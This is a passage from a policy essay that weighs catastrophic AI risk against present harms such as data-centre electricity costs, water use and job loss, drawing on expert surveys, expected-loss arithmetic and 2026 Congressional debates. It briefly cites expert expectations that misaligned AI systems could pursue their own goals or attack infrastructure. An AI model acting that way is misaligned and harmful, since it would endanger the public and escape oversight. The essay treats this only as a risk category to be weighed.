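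Step 4 is the weakest, because it assumes that institutions serve people mainly out of need. Oil states offer a partial test, since a government that lives on oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Many oil states may have been autocratic for reasons that predate their oil. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

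Pensioners are another difficulty for step 4. Most do no paid work and cannot hurt an employer by striking, yet governments in rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Political rights can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers, who expect to be old one day and want the system to last. Every oil state also still needs people to staff its army and police. No government has yet had AI systems that did that work as well, so we cannot tell from history how such a government would treat its citizens. Step 4 is a serious possibility, which is all that Bales's standard requires, but nobody has shown that it is probable.

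Even if the whole argument is right, helping displaced workers and preventing disempowerment are different tasks. Unemployment benefits help cover living costs, but a population living on benefits depends more than before on the goodwill of whoever pays them. Kulveit and colleagues focus more on measuring how much of the economy AI accounts for, limiting its influence over important decisions and strengthening people's control over institutions. Both tasks need information about AI's effect on jobs. Officials who know which vacancies have disappeared because of AI can plan retraining and see how far step 1 has gone.

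Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) that AI safety concentrates on harmful content, manipulation, and cyber and biological threats, and neglects what AI does to people's livelihoods. They want support for workers through the transition, and collective licences under which AI companies would pay for the work they train models on. Their main concerns are inequality and the loss of meaningful work, so the paper supports premises (1) and (2) more than the claim that job loss leads to catastrophe. But the licences could also matter for disempowerment, because people keep some bargaining power as long as companies need their writing and art and have to pay for them. That power would fade if models learned to improve without new human work.

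### Whether energy and water fit as well

Bales's list of harms, which Bales notes is incomplete, leaves out AI's effect on the climate. Almost any harm could go on such a list, since most social problems make others slightly worse. A stricter test is whether a catastrophe would become much less likely if the harm disappeared. Job loss meets this test in the argument from disempowerment, because the other steps depend on it. Water use does not, because if every data centre stopped using water, towns such as The Dalles would be better off but none of the routes to catastrophe would change.

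Climate change is harder to dismiss because it is large and interacts with other crises. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air roughly double or triple the warming that emissions cause directly. But these feedbacks amplify the warming from everyone's emissions alike, so they do not increase data centres' share. The IEA's projection for data centre emissions in 2035 is less than 1% of today's carbon dioxide emissions from energy.

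Pérez-Ortiz mainly argues that an AI system can do what its designers wanted, and in that sense be well aligned, while the way people use it makes an environmental problem worse. The paper's clearest example is the self-driving car. In one study, better routing and smoother driving cut a car's operating emissions by an average of 21%. But people who can work or sleep in the car may travel further, and estimates of the extra distance range from 2% to 47%. An increase of about 27%, well within that range, would cancel the saving (1.27 × 0.79 ≈ 1). Self-driving electric cars have about 8% higher emissions than ordinary electric cars, according to one estimate that counts manufacturing and infrastructure.

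The extra driving by owners of self-driving cars is a rebound effect. The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI would be safe if it did what its designers wanted, but it does not connect data centres to catastrophic risk. Testing the cars' software before release would not show how far their owners will choose to commute. A government could discourage the extra driving with a tax on fuel or distance, which would work whether a person or a computer was driving.

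Disempowerment might later make data centres' electricity use more harmful. If their consumption kept doubling every five years, as the IEA expects between 2025 and 2030, it would reach a little over a quarter of today's world consumption around 2045, and their owners would be bidding against households for a large part of the supply. People who had lost both their wages and their influence could not pay more or vote for a government that protected them, as people with good incomes could. A rule that made each data centre pay for its own substation would help them little.

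## How to rank uncertain catastrophes against present and measurable harms

Premise (a) of the dilution objection, that catastrophic risk deserves more effort than the wider effects, is hard to test. An auditor can add up what data centres have cost PJM's customers, but the catastrophe has not happened and may never happen.

### What goes into a ranking

*Severity* is how much harm an event would do, and *likelihood* is the chance that it happens in a given period. *Expected loss* is severity multiplied by likelihood, added up over the possible outcomes. For example, a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million. *Tractability* is how much of the loss a given amount of extra effort would prevent. *Neglect* is how little effort the problem already gets. It matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the easiest and most useful steps.

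Here are three problems with invented numbers:

| | Pandemic that a model helped someone start | Grid costs passed on to households | Turbine fumes near homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood in a year | 0.1% | certain | certain |
| Severity | $10 trillion | $9 billion | $200 million |
| Expected loss | $10 billion | $9 billion | $200 million |
| Share that an extra $10 million of effort prevents | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |
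| Loss prevented | $10 million | $90 million | $40 million |

The pandemic ranks first on severity, last on likelihood, and narrowly first on expected loss. But the extra $10 million does the most good on household bills, and it does more good on the turbines than on the pandemic, even though the turbines have by far the smallest expected loss. This order could reverse if nobody had worked on the pandemic yet, because the first $10 million might then pay for the obvious safeguards and prevent 2% of the expected loss, or $200 million. Neglect is a reason to expect a large share in the fourth row, so anyone who has already estimated that share should not count neglect again.

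People who call catastrophic risk "bigger" usually mean its severity or expected loss. But premise (a) is about effort, so it depends on the bottom row.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two kinds of harm. It reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Each expert had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

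The 24 rated risks come from the AI Risk Repository, a database that combines existing lists of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found that 38% of the 65 lists in one version included environmental harm and 41% included inequality or worse jobs. By comparison, 48% included AI pursuing its own goals and 25% included dangerous capabilities. Environmental and socioeconomic harms are therefore a normal part of such lists, although a list can include a risk without implying that it is large.

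The experts scored each risk they knew about by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The points showed how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. They scored each risk once for "business as usual" and once for a future in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm. The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm comes from the trade news site PPC Land.

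| Risk | Experts who rated it | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | more than 11% | 11% |

In the last column, environmental harm is as likely to be "catastrophic" as dangerous capabilities, which a supporter of broad scope could use against premise (a). But the expected losses may still differ, because "catastrophic" covers everything from a $100 billion loss, less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, to the end of humanity. One panel member pointed out that if a million software engineers with $100,000 salaries were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that went well. The pay lost from the missing white-collar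 jobs would also count, at $120 billion a year, if AI caused the whole gap. If AI caused a third of it, the loss would be $40 billion a year, which fits no level because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

Environmental harm has the same problem. The IEA's projections imply that data centres will emit roughly 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2025 and 2030, and AI may account for about half. At $190 of damage per tonne, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate, AI's half would do about $110 billion of damage, spread over the whole world and a very long time. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, gives a dollar figure for catastrophic financial loss but also describes it as "economic collapse". An expert who went by the dollar figure could call AI's damage catastrophic and almost certain,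 while one who went by the description would put the chance near zero.

The study's other measure, *mean severity*, has a different flaw: it can give the same score to risks with very different expected losses. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* chart numbers the severity levels from 1 to 5 and averages them, weighted by their probabilities. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does one with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. The expected financial loss is at most $100 million for the first risk and at least $50 billion for the second, which is at least 500 times as much. The five risks with the highest averages include dangerous capabilities and weapons but not environmental harm or unemployment. Their averages all lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means little.

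The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. Some doubted that current AI could have goals of its own, while others expected misaligned systems to be capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure by 2030. One expert expected environmental harm to stay minor or moderate at companies that managed their energy use well, while another called it a top risk that no one was likely to tackle. Saeri and colleagues set a formal threshold for consensus on who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but not on severity. The published margins, such as 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities, show the uncertainty in the panel's average rather than the range of individual views.

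A Delphi study collects beliefs, and experts can agree and still be wrong. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered, so they may worry more than other experts would. Different people rated each risk, and a hydrologist who had never worked on AI would not have qualified. The experts may also have been rating environmental problems in general. Commenting on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If the change would be small, AI may have become associated with risks it has not increased. One panelist described the environmental risk as "already severe without AI".

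According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the probabilities should not be added together because the categories overlap. For example, the list includes both "competitive dynamics" and the harms that such competition makes more likely.

The panel did not rate tractability, but the gap between the last two columns is some evidence about it. The experts estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and 5 for environmental harm. However, each expert imagined their own set of measures, nobody estimated what those measures would cost, and a higher initial risk leaves more room for reduction. The study gives good grounds for taking both kinds of harm seriously, but it does not show where a government's next million dollars would do the most good.

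### The case for putting catastrophe first

Policymakers who lack a reliable probability for a catastrophe can still calculate how likely it would have to be for its expected loss to match a harm that is already happening. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, which makes a million deaths a loss of $13 trillion. PJM's market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of one year's capacity costs to data centres. The expected loss from a catastrophe that kills a million people exceeds that amount if its chance in a given year is above about 1 in 1,400. The chance would have to be about 1 in 325 to match $40 billion of lost pay.

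Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the chance that AI kills at least 800 million people by 2030. In the best-known tournament, held in 2022, people with a record of accurate forecasting gave the low figure and specialists gave the high one. These estimates imply 80,000 to 2.8 million expected deaths, or 10,000 to 350,000 a year over the eight years. At $13 million per death, the low end is $130 billion a year, which is well above PJM's extra costs and about the same as the lost pay if AI caused the whole gap in white-collar jobs. The total would be lower with a smaller value for deaths in poorer countries, and higher if it included catastrophes that killed fewer than 800 million. The expected loss from catastrophic risk is therefore well above that from higher electricity bills. Whether it also exceeds the loss from displaced jobs depends on which forecasters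 are right and how many jobs AI displaces.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. This argument is powerful for anyone who thinks those possible lives count. But it does not apply to most of what SB 53 covers, since an incident with 51 casualties does not threaten future generations.

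Irreversibility is a separate reason to give weight to catastrophic risks. A regulator can order a refund if households are overcharged for a substation, but nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of developing wild land to show that when people expect to learn more later, it is worth giving up some benefit now to avoid a step they cannot reverse. Some of AI's wider effects are also hard to reverse. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and young people who start work in a bad job market often earn less for years.

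Few people have a personal reason to lobby against a catastrophe that has not happened. By contrast, residents can hear a data center's cooling fans and read their own bills, so they go to meetings and vote. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act almost unanimously while the frontier safety bill was still a draft. This imbalance supports extra effort on catastrophic risk, although researchers have also neglected some of the wider effects, such as water use.

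### The case against

The tournament's high estimate is 35 times its low one, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which is closer to the truth. Some critics conclude that expected loss is the wrong tool, because anyone can make a remote danger outrank a present one by imagining enough victims. Philosophers call the extreme version *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly a lie. This is a good objection to acting on one-in-a-trillion chances. It doesn't apply to a 1 in 10,000 chance that hundreds of millions of people will die within eight years, and governments routinely spend money to reduce smaller risks than that.

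A better version of the objection is that it's hard to tell what work on catastrophic risk achieves. If a regulator changes who pays for a substation, people can check the bills to see whether it worked. But if California collects safety reports for ten years and there is no disaster, the reports may have helped or there may never have been a danger. People working on catastrophic risk can waste effort for a long time without finding out, so the fourth row of the table, the share of the loss that extra effort prevents, is largely guesswork for these risks. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would be enough to change the ranking.

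Other critics reject adding up losses across people. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that we should compare individuals' complaints one against one, and on some versions of this view a complaint is weaker when the harm is less likely to reach that person. If AI has a 0.01% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, as the forecasters estimate, each person's chance of dying is 1 in 100,000. That is a weaker complaint than that of a child whose asthma gets worse because of a gas turbine. At the specialists' 0.35%, each person's chance is about 1 in 2,900. The Environmental Protection Agency generally decides to clean up a toxic site if the extra lifetime risk of cancer is above 1 in 10,000. By that standard, the individual complaint about catastrophe is serious on the specialists' estimate but fairly weak on the forecasters'.

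People who live beside a turbine can also appeal to justice. They are harmed so that a company and its customers can benefit, and the company owes them compensation even if its money would do more good elsewhere, just as a driver who hits a parked car owes the owner a repair. Because the duty falls on the company, enforcing it takes few resources from the people who test models. The same principle applies to frontier developers, who expose everyone to a risk that most people never agreed to. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models.

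### Why a ranking does not settle how to divide effort

Even if premise (a) is true and catastrophic risk deserves nine times the weight of the wider effects, whether it should get all the effort depends on how quickly the benefits of extra effort shrink.

Let *x* be the effort on catastrophic risk and *y* the effort on the wider effects, with ten units to share. A common way to model diminishing returns is to make the benefit of each proportional to the logarithm of the effort, so the total is 9 ln *x* + 1 ln *y*. The next unit is worth 9/*x* on catastrophic risk and 1/*y* on the wider effects. If these values differ, moving effort to the problem where it is worth more raises the total, so the best division makes them equal. They are equal when *x* is 9 and *y* is 1. In general, each problem gets a share of the budget equal to its share of the weights.

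With *constant returns*, the tenth unit does as much good as the first, and the total is 9*x* + *y*.

| Catastrophic risk | Wider effects | Total with diminishing returns | Total with constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 16.1 | 50 |
| 8 | 2 | 19.4 | 74 |
| 9 | 1 | 19.8 | 82 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 19.6 | 86 |
| 10 | 0 | minus infinity | 90 |

Constant returns send everything to the larger weight, and they would do so even if the weights were 5.1 and 4.9. (The minus infinity is a quirk of the logarithm, which treats a problem that gets no effort at all as infinitely bad.)

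Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, the international risk management standard, as advising organisations to spread effort in proportion to expected harm. In the model, this advice holds only if the same effort removes the same fraction of each harm. If it removes twice as large a fraction of the wider effects as of catastrophic harm, the weight on the wider effects should double.

The best split also depends on what other people are already doing. Suppose utility regulators and residents' groups already put 5 units into the wider effects and nobody works on catastrophic risk. The ten new units bring the total to 15, and the best split is 13.5 for catastrophic risk and 1.5 for the wider effects. The wider effects already have more than 1.5, so all ten new units should go to catastrophic risk. A supporter of narrow scope can therefore accept diminishing returns, but then has to show that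 other people are already doing enough about the wider effects.

All of this assumes a fixed budget, which is premise (b). The right shape for the returns also depends on whose effort it is.

A logarithm describes the returns to research fairly well. Officials learn much more from the first careful study of a town's water supply than from the fiftieth, and the same is true of tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen. A funder that cared nine times as much about catastrophic risk as about water should therefore still pay for some work on water.

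A regulator needs a minimum number of staff to be useful. Suppose that testing frontier models takes at least six specialists and inspecting large data centres takes at least six inspectors. A regulator with ten staff could do neither job if it split them evenly, so it should choose one. It would need at least twelve to do both. Beyond those minimums, each extra hire adds less as the staff get through the most important cases. Skills also limit how far a government can move effort between jobs, since an air-quality inspector with a free afternoon can't spend it testing models.

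**Legislators.** Neither curve fits a bill well, because a bill that falls short prevents no harm. The Ratepayer Protection Act, for example, fell three votes short in the Senate. Legislators therefore have reason to concentrate on one bill until it passes or fails before moving to the next. They may do better to start with a bill that doesn't have the largest weight. If a frontier safety bill has a weight of 9 and a 5% chance of passing this session, and a ratepayer bill has a weight of 1 and an 80% chance, the same month of negotiation is worth 0.45 on the first and 0.8 on the second.

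## Whether concern and political attention are limited

The dilution objection holds only if effort is limited, which is premise (b), and if covering the wider effects takes some of that effort away from catastrophic risk, which is premise (c). Both premises are true by assumption in the invented budgets used so far, but real budgets vary. The Senate has a fixed number of working days in a year, whereas a foundation can decide to spend more next year. It is not obvious that people have a maximum amount of worry. The objection could therefore be right about legislators' time and wrong about public concern.

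### How much the total has to grow

Suppose that people put 100 units of effort into AI policy, all of it on catastrophic risk. They then broaden the policy to cover the wider effects, which brings in new people and money, and 60% of the larger total goes to catastrophic risk. Work on catastrophic risk has increased only if the new total is above about 167 units, which means total effort has grown by more than two thirds. In general, if catastrophic risk keeps a share *s* of the total, the total has to become more than 1/*s* times as large for that work to increase.

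| Share that stays on catastrophic risk | Growth needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 40% | 150% |
| 20% | 400% |

A small group can reach the figures at the bottom, though they look daunting. Suppose a safety organisation with ten staff joins a campaign against data centres that has 50 active members, and two of the staff work on the campaign full time. The organisation makes up for the loss of their work on catastrophic risk if the campaigners spend 4% of their time on it, or about one meeting in 25. The combined group is six times the size of the original organisation, so it does as much work on catastrophic risk as before if it spends one sixth of its effort there. If the campaigners never take an interest in catastrophic risk, no amount of growth makes up for the lost work.

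The test counts only effort on catastrophic risk, so someone who also values work on the wider effects will accept less growth in total effort. With the 9 to 1 weights used earlier and constant returns, total effort needs to grow by about 55% if catastrophic risk gets a 60% share.

If the total effort available for AI policy cannot grow, also covering energy, water, jobs and local effects always leaves less for catastrophic risk, unless some of that effort was being wasted. So it matters which kinds of effort, such as public concern or political attention, can grow.

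### Public concern

Psychologists call one version of premise (b) the *finite pool of worry*, the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Elke Weber's *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) used it to help explain why climate change alarmed so few people. Part of its evidence was that farmers in Argentina became less concerned about politics as they became more concerned about the climate, although the political risks had not changed.

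The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test. If worry is finite, a new disease that was killing thousands of people a week should have made people worry less about climate change. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, 2021). Sisco and colleagues distinguished worry from attention and found that as people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less (*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, 2023).

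The distinction between concern and attention also seems right for AI. A person can still fear a loss of control over AI while spending their free time on a planning dispute, and a politician who judges public concern by phone calls will hear only about the dispute.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the main experiments on AI, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They conducted three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how concerned the groups were about catastrophe and about present problems.

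The headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present problems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about a future disaster. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

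Samples of this size can detect fairly small effects, so a large distraction effect from reading headlines would have shown up. If each experiment had 3,600 people in four equal groups, for example, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about a tenth of a standard deviation.

This is good evidence against the distraction hypothesis, at least for individuals, but it does not test the dilution objection, which concerns the opposite effect. To test dilution, researchers would need to show people headlines about water and electricity bills and then ask how much they worry about catastrophe. The group that read about present threats comes closest, but discrimination and misinformation are not among the wider effects, and a dispute over a nearby building may affect people differently from either.

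Survey participants can also give every problem the top score, whereas a voter chooses one candidate and a campaigner has a limited number of evenings. Reading a few headlines once is also very different from seeing two years of local news about a data centre. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat chatbots as human, likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

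Hoes and Gilardi also found that people care more about present harms than catastrophic ones. This should worry supporters of broad scope who mainly want to reduce catastrophic risk, because a broad campaign that follows its members' priorities will probably spend most of its time on jobs and household bills. If catastrophic risk gets a fifth of the effort, the broad campaign must be five times as large as a narrow one to do the same amount of work on it.

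### News coverage

News coverage is more obviously limited than worry, because a bulletin has a fixed length. But stories about data centres and catastrophic risk compete with inflation, wars and football as well as with each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of the news is about data centres and 2% is about catastrophic risk, and that data centres then rise to 6%. If the extra stories displace all other news in proportion, coverage of catastrophic risk falls to about 1.96%, a change too small to notice. If editors instead hold AI's total share at 6%, coverage of catastrophic risk falls to zero.

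Whether coverage of one harm displaces coverage of the other therefore depends largely on whether editors treat them as the same topic. One aim of a broad policy scope is to get people to see both harms as parts of a single issue, and the more it succeeds, the more likely the two are to compete for the same news slot.

Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that the public and Congress can pay attention to more than one AI issue at a time. In September, with opposition to data centres already intense, alarm about catastrophe grew after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning of human extinction. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development. Autonomous cyberattacks had added to the alarm, according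 to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Years of stories about water and electricity had evidently not stopped the public or Congress from noticing catastrophic risk. It might have received even more coverage without those stories, but events seem to have affected that coverage far more than the scope of anyone's policy did.

### Money

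Money did not move away from work on AI's present harms in the short run, although people who feared distraction predicted in 2023 that it would. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also raised its support for the research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, a fierce critic of the statement, from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a similar group announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme over five years.

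Google searches in 2022 and 2023 support the same conclusion, though more weakly. After allowing for general interest in AI, a rise in searches about existential risk was associated with more searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, somewhat fewer about AI and copyright, and no clear change for most other critics and organisations. This is limited evidence about cause because ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything related to AI in those years. Work on present harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

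All these numbers concern distraction. Dilution concerns the money that donors give to work on catastrophic risk. A few large donors supply much of it, above all Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and they chose the field because of how bad a catastrophe would be. A residents' group in Michigan raises its money from residents. Both budgets are limited, but they hardly overlap, so spending from one does not reduce the other unless a safety donor decides to broaden its grants. That donor would then face the break-even test in its simplest form, because the total would grow only by whatever its grants attracted from others.

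### What Congress did with its time

The dilution objection is strongest for legislative time, because campaigns cannot add days to a session. As of 21 July 2026, the House and Senate had 33 shared working days left in the year, according to Duball (2026), *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Congress had bills on both catastrophic risk and AI's other effects, so the rest of the year was a rough natural experiment in whether the two compete for time.

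| 2026 | Data-centre costs | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| June | Members introduce the Ratepayer Protection Act | Six lawmakers introduce a bipartisan framework; party leaders respond coolly |
| July | House committee approves the act | No federal framework has left committee |
| Mid-September | House passes the act | House leaders rule out action before the elections; three senators negotiate a draft |
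| 29 and 30 September | Senate falls short of the 60 votes needed | Senate talks stall |
| 19 November | Senate passes a wider energy bill with cost rules | No bill has passed either chamber |

The House voted 417 to 3 on the ratepayer bill in the same week that Congress had its most intense debate ever about catastrophic risk. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs was the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections. Someone who saw only the table might conclude that data centres had displaced frontier safety.

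Congress did not lack proposals on frontier safety. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes three that members had already introduced:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks that say whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Their bill would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.
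- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control.
- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted a "kill switch" in powerful models and would have let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

The fourth proposal was the Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating, which would impose a duty of care on developers. Rozen adds that under the draft, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people close to the talks thought it was the only viable safety bill before 2027. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in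 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiators might not even manage to introduce it before the election.

### Displacement or opposition

Three obstacles stood in the way of the frontier bills, and each would probably have been enough by itself.

President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said existing powers over the companies were ample. Rozen took this to mean that Trump would not sign new rules. Supporters would have needed 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto. Speaker Mike Johnson, who controls what reaches the House floor, said of the companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate". Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Johnson signalled the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess.

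Members of Congress who wanted a law disagreed about state powers. The Obernolte and Trahan bill lost the support of some safety advocates and Democrats because it would have overridden state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not expect a vote because the schedule was tight and there were other priorities. But the ratepayer bill took up little floor time. Before October, it had one roll call in the House and, in the Senate, a brief request to pass it without a vote and one failed procedural motion. The frontier negotiators could not have used that time, because they had no agreed text to bring to the floor.

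Trump wanted action on data-centre costs, as E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers* indicates, and opposed action on frontier models. In the same weeks and the same Congress, the first subject got votes and the second did not. This is only one case, and the two bills differ in many other ways, but Trump's attitude explains the different outcomes much better than competition for time does.

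Something closer to displacement happened within the debate over data centres, where one proposal drew attention from another. In June Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, unexpectedly called for a national moratorium. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* reported that his call overshadowed that day's vote on the ratepayer bill and exposed new divisions over how strictly to regulate the industry. The committee still approved the bill in July, and the House passed it almost unanimously.

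### Since the elections

Data centres were prominent in the November campaigns. Soon afterwards, on 19 November, the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33. The bill would mainly overhaul energy permitting. It would also direct federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, whereas the Ratepayer Protection Act would only make state regulators consider a standard. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, that data centres would pay about $55 billion towards transmission costs over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy. Utilities would have to report separately how much electricity they sell to data centres. The bill still needed the House's approval.

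Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including Chuck Schumer, who had called the Ratepayer Protection Act toothless seven weeks earlier. In those seven weeks the Senate took up data-centre costs twice and did not take up frontier safety.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda ("The 2026 Midterms and AI", November 2026). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any new rules will still have to survive a presidential veto. Londono sees this as a chance for lighter regulation that meets the main concerns. Supporters of binding limits on frontier models will see the veto as the main obstacle, and dropping data centres from the agenda would not remove it.

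If the energy bill becomes law, it could help frontier safety by clearing a popular and time-consuming subject from the calendar before the new Congress starts. Or, as Masley fears, it could hurt frontier safety by satisfying voters who wanted their representatives to do something about AI.

### Whether politicians can claim to have dealt with AI

Masley worries that a politician who backs a data-centre moratorium will get the credit for dealing with AI, and that frontier rules will then look unnecessary. This worry assumes that voters treat very different measures as equivalent. Masley admits to not really knowing whether it is right, but notes that political commentary increasingly describes a moratorium as the toughest position a candidate can take.

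Politicians do try to claim credit. Johnson presented the ratepayer bill as a demand on "AI companies". Senator Husted tied it to American leadership in AI in his office's *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026). Senate Democrats dismissed it as little more than political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026). Senator Cramer said that action by the federal energy regulator made a law less urgent. This is the mechanism Masley describes, except that the regulator's action and the law both concerned electricity.

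It is harder to show that credit for dealing with electricity carries over to catastrophic risk, and Masley's own evidence suggests that it might not. He cites a poll by the climate news site Heatmap to show that the backlash is mostly about data centres. Very few opponents in that poll gave reasons connected with AI safety when asked to explain in their own words. People who object to a data centre because of its water use and their electricity bills do not think of stopping it as AI policy, so stopping it should not make them feel that somebody has dealt with AI. Credit can carry over only among voters who already see electricity and catastrophic risk as parts of the same issue, and advocates of a broad scope hope to increase the number of such voters.

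Legislators also often work on both kinds of issue. Hawley and Blumenthal, who sponsored the bill to test advanced models, have a data centre bill that goes much further than the ratepayer bill. According to E&E News, it would require new data centres to have their own power supply, separate from the grid, and existing ones to leave the grid within ten years. In September they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the testing bill. Klobuchar was negotiating the frontier draft in the same month she voted to take up the ratepayer bill. Senators who wanted only to appear active on AI could have worked on electricity alone. These members are unusually active, however, so they are weak evidence about colleagues who voted for the ratepayer bill and then went home to campaign.

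The states show no consistent pattern. New York acted on both subjects, while Illinois passed a frontier law but not its bill on data centres' costs. In Congress, measures on those costs had more success than frontier measures. New York's record suggests that one subject does not regularly displace the other, but its frontier law came before its pause on permits, and Masley's worry is about the opposite order.

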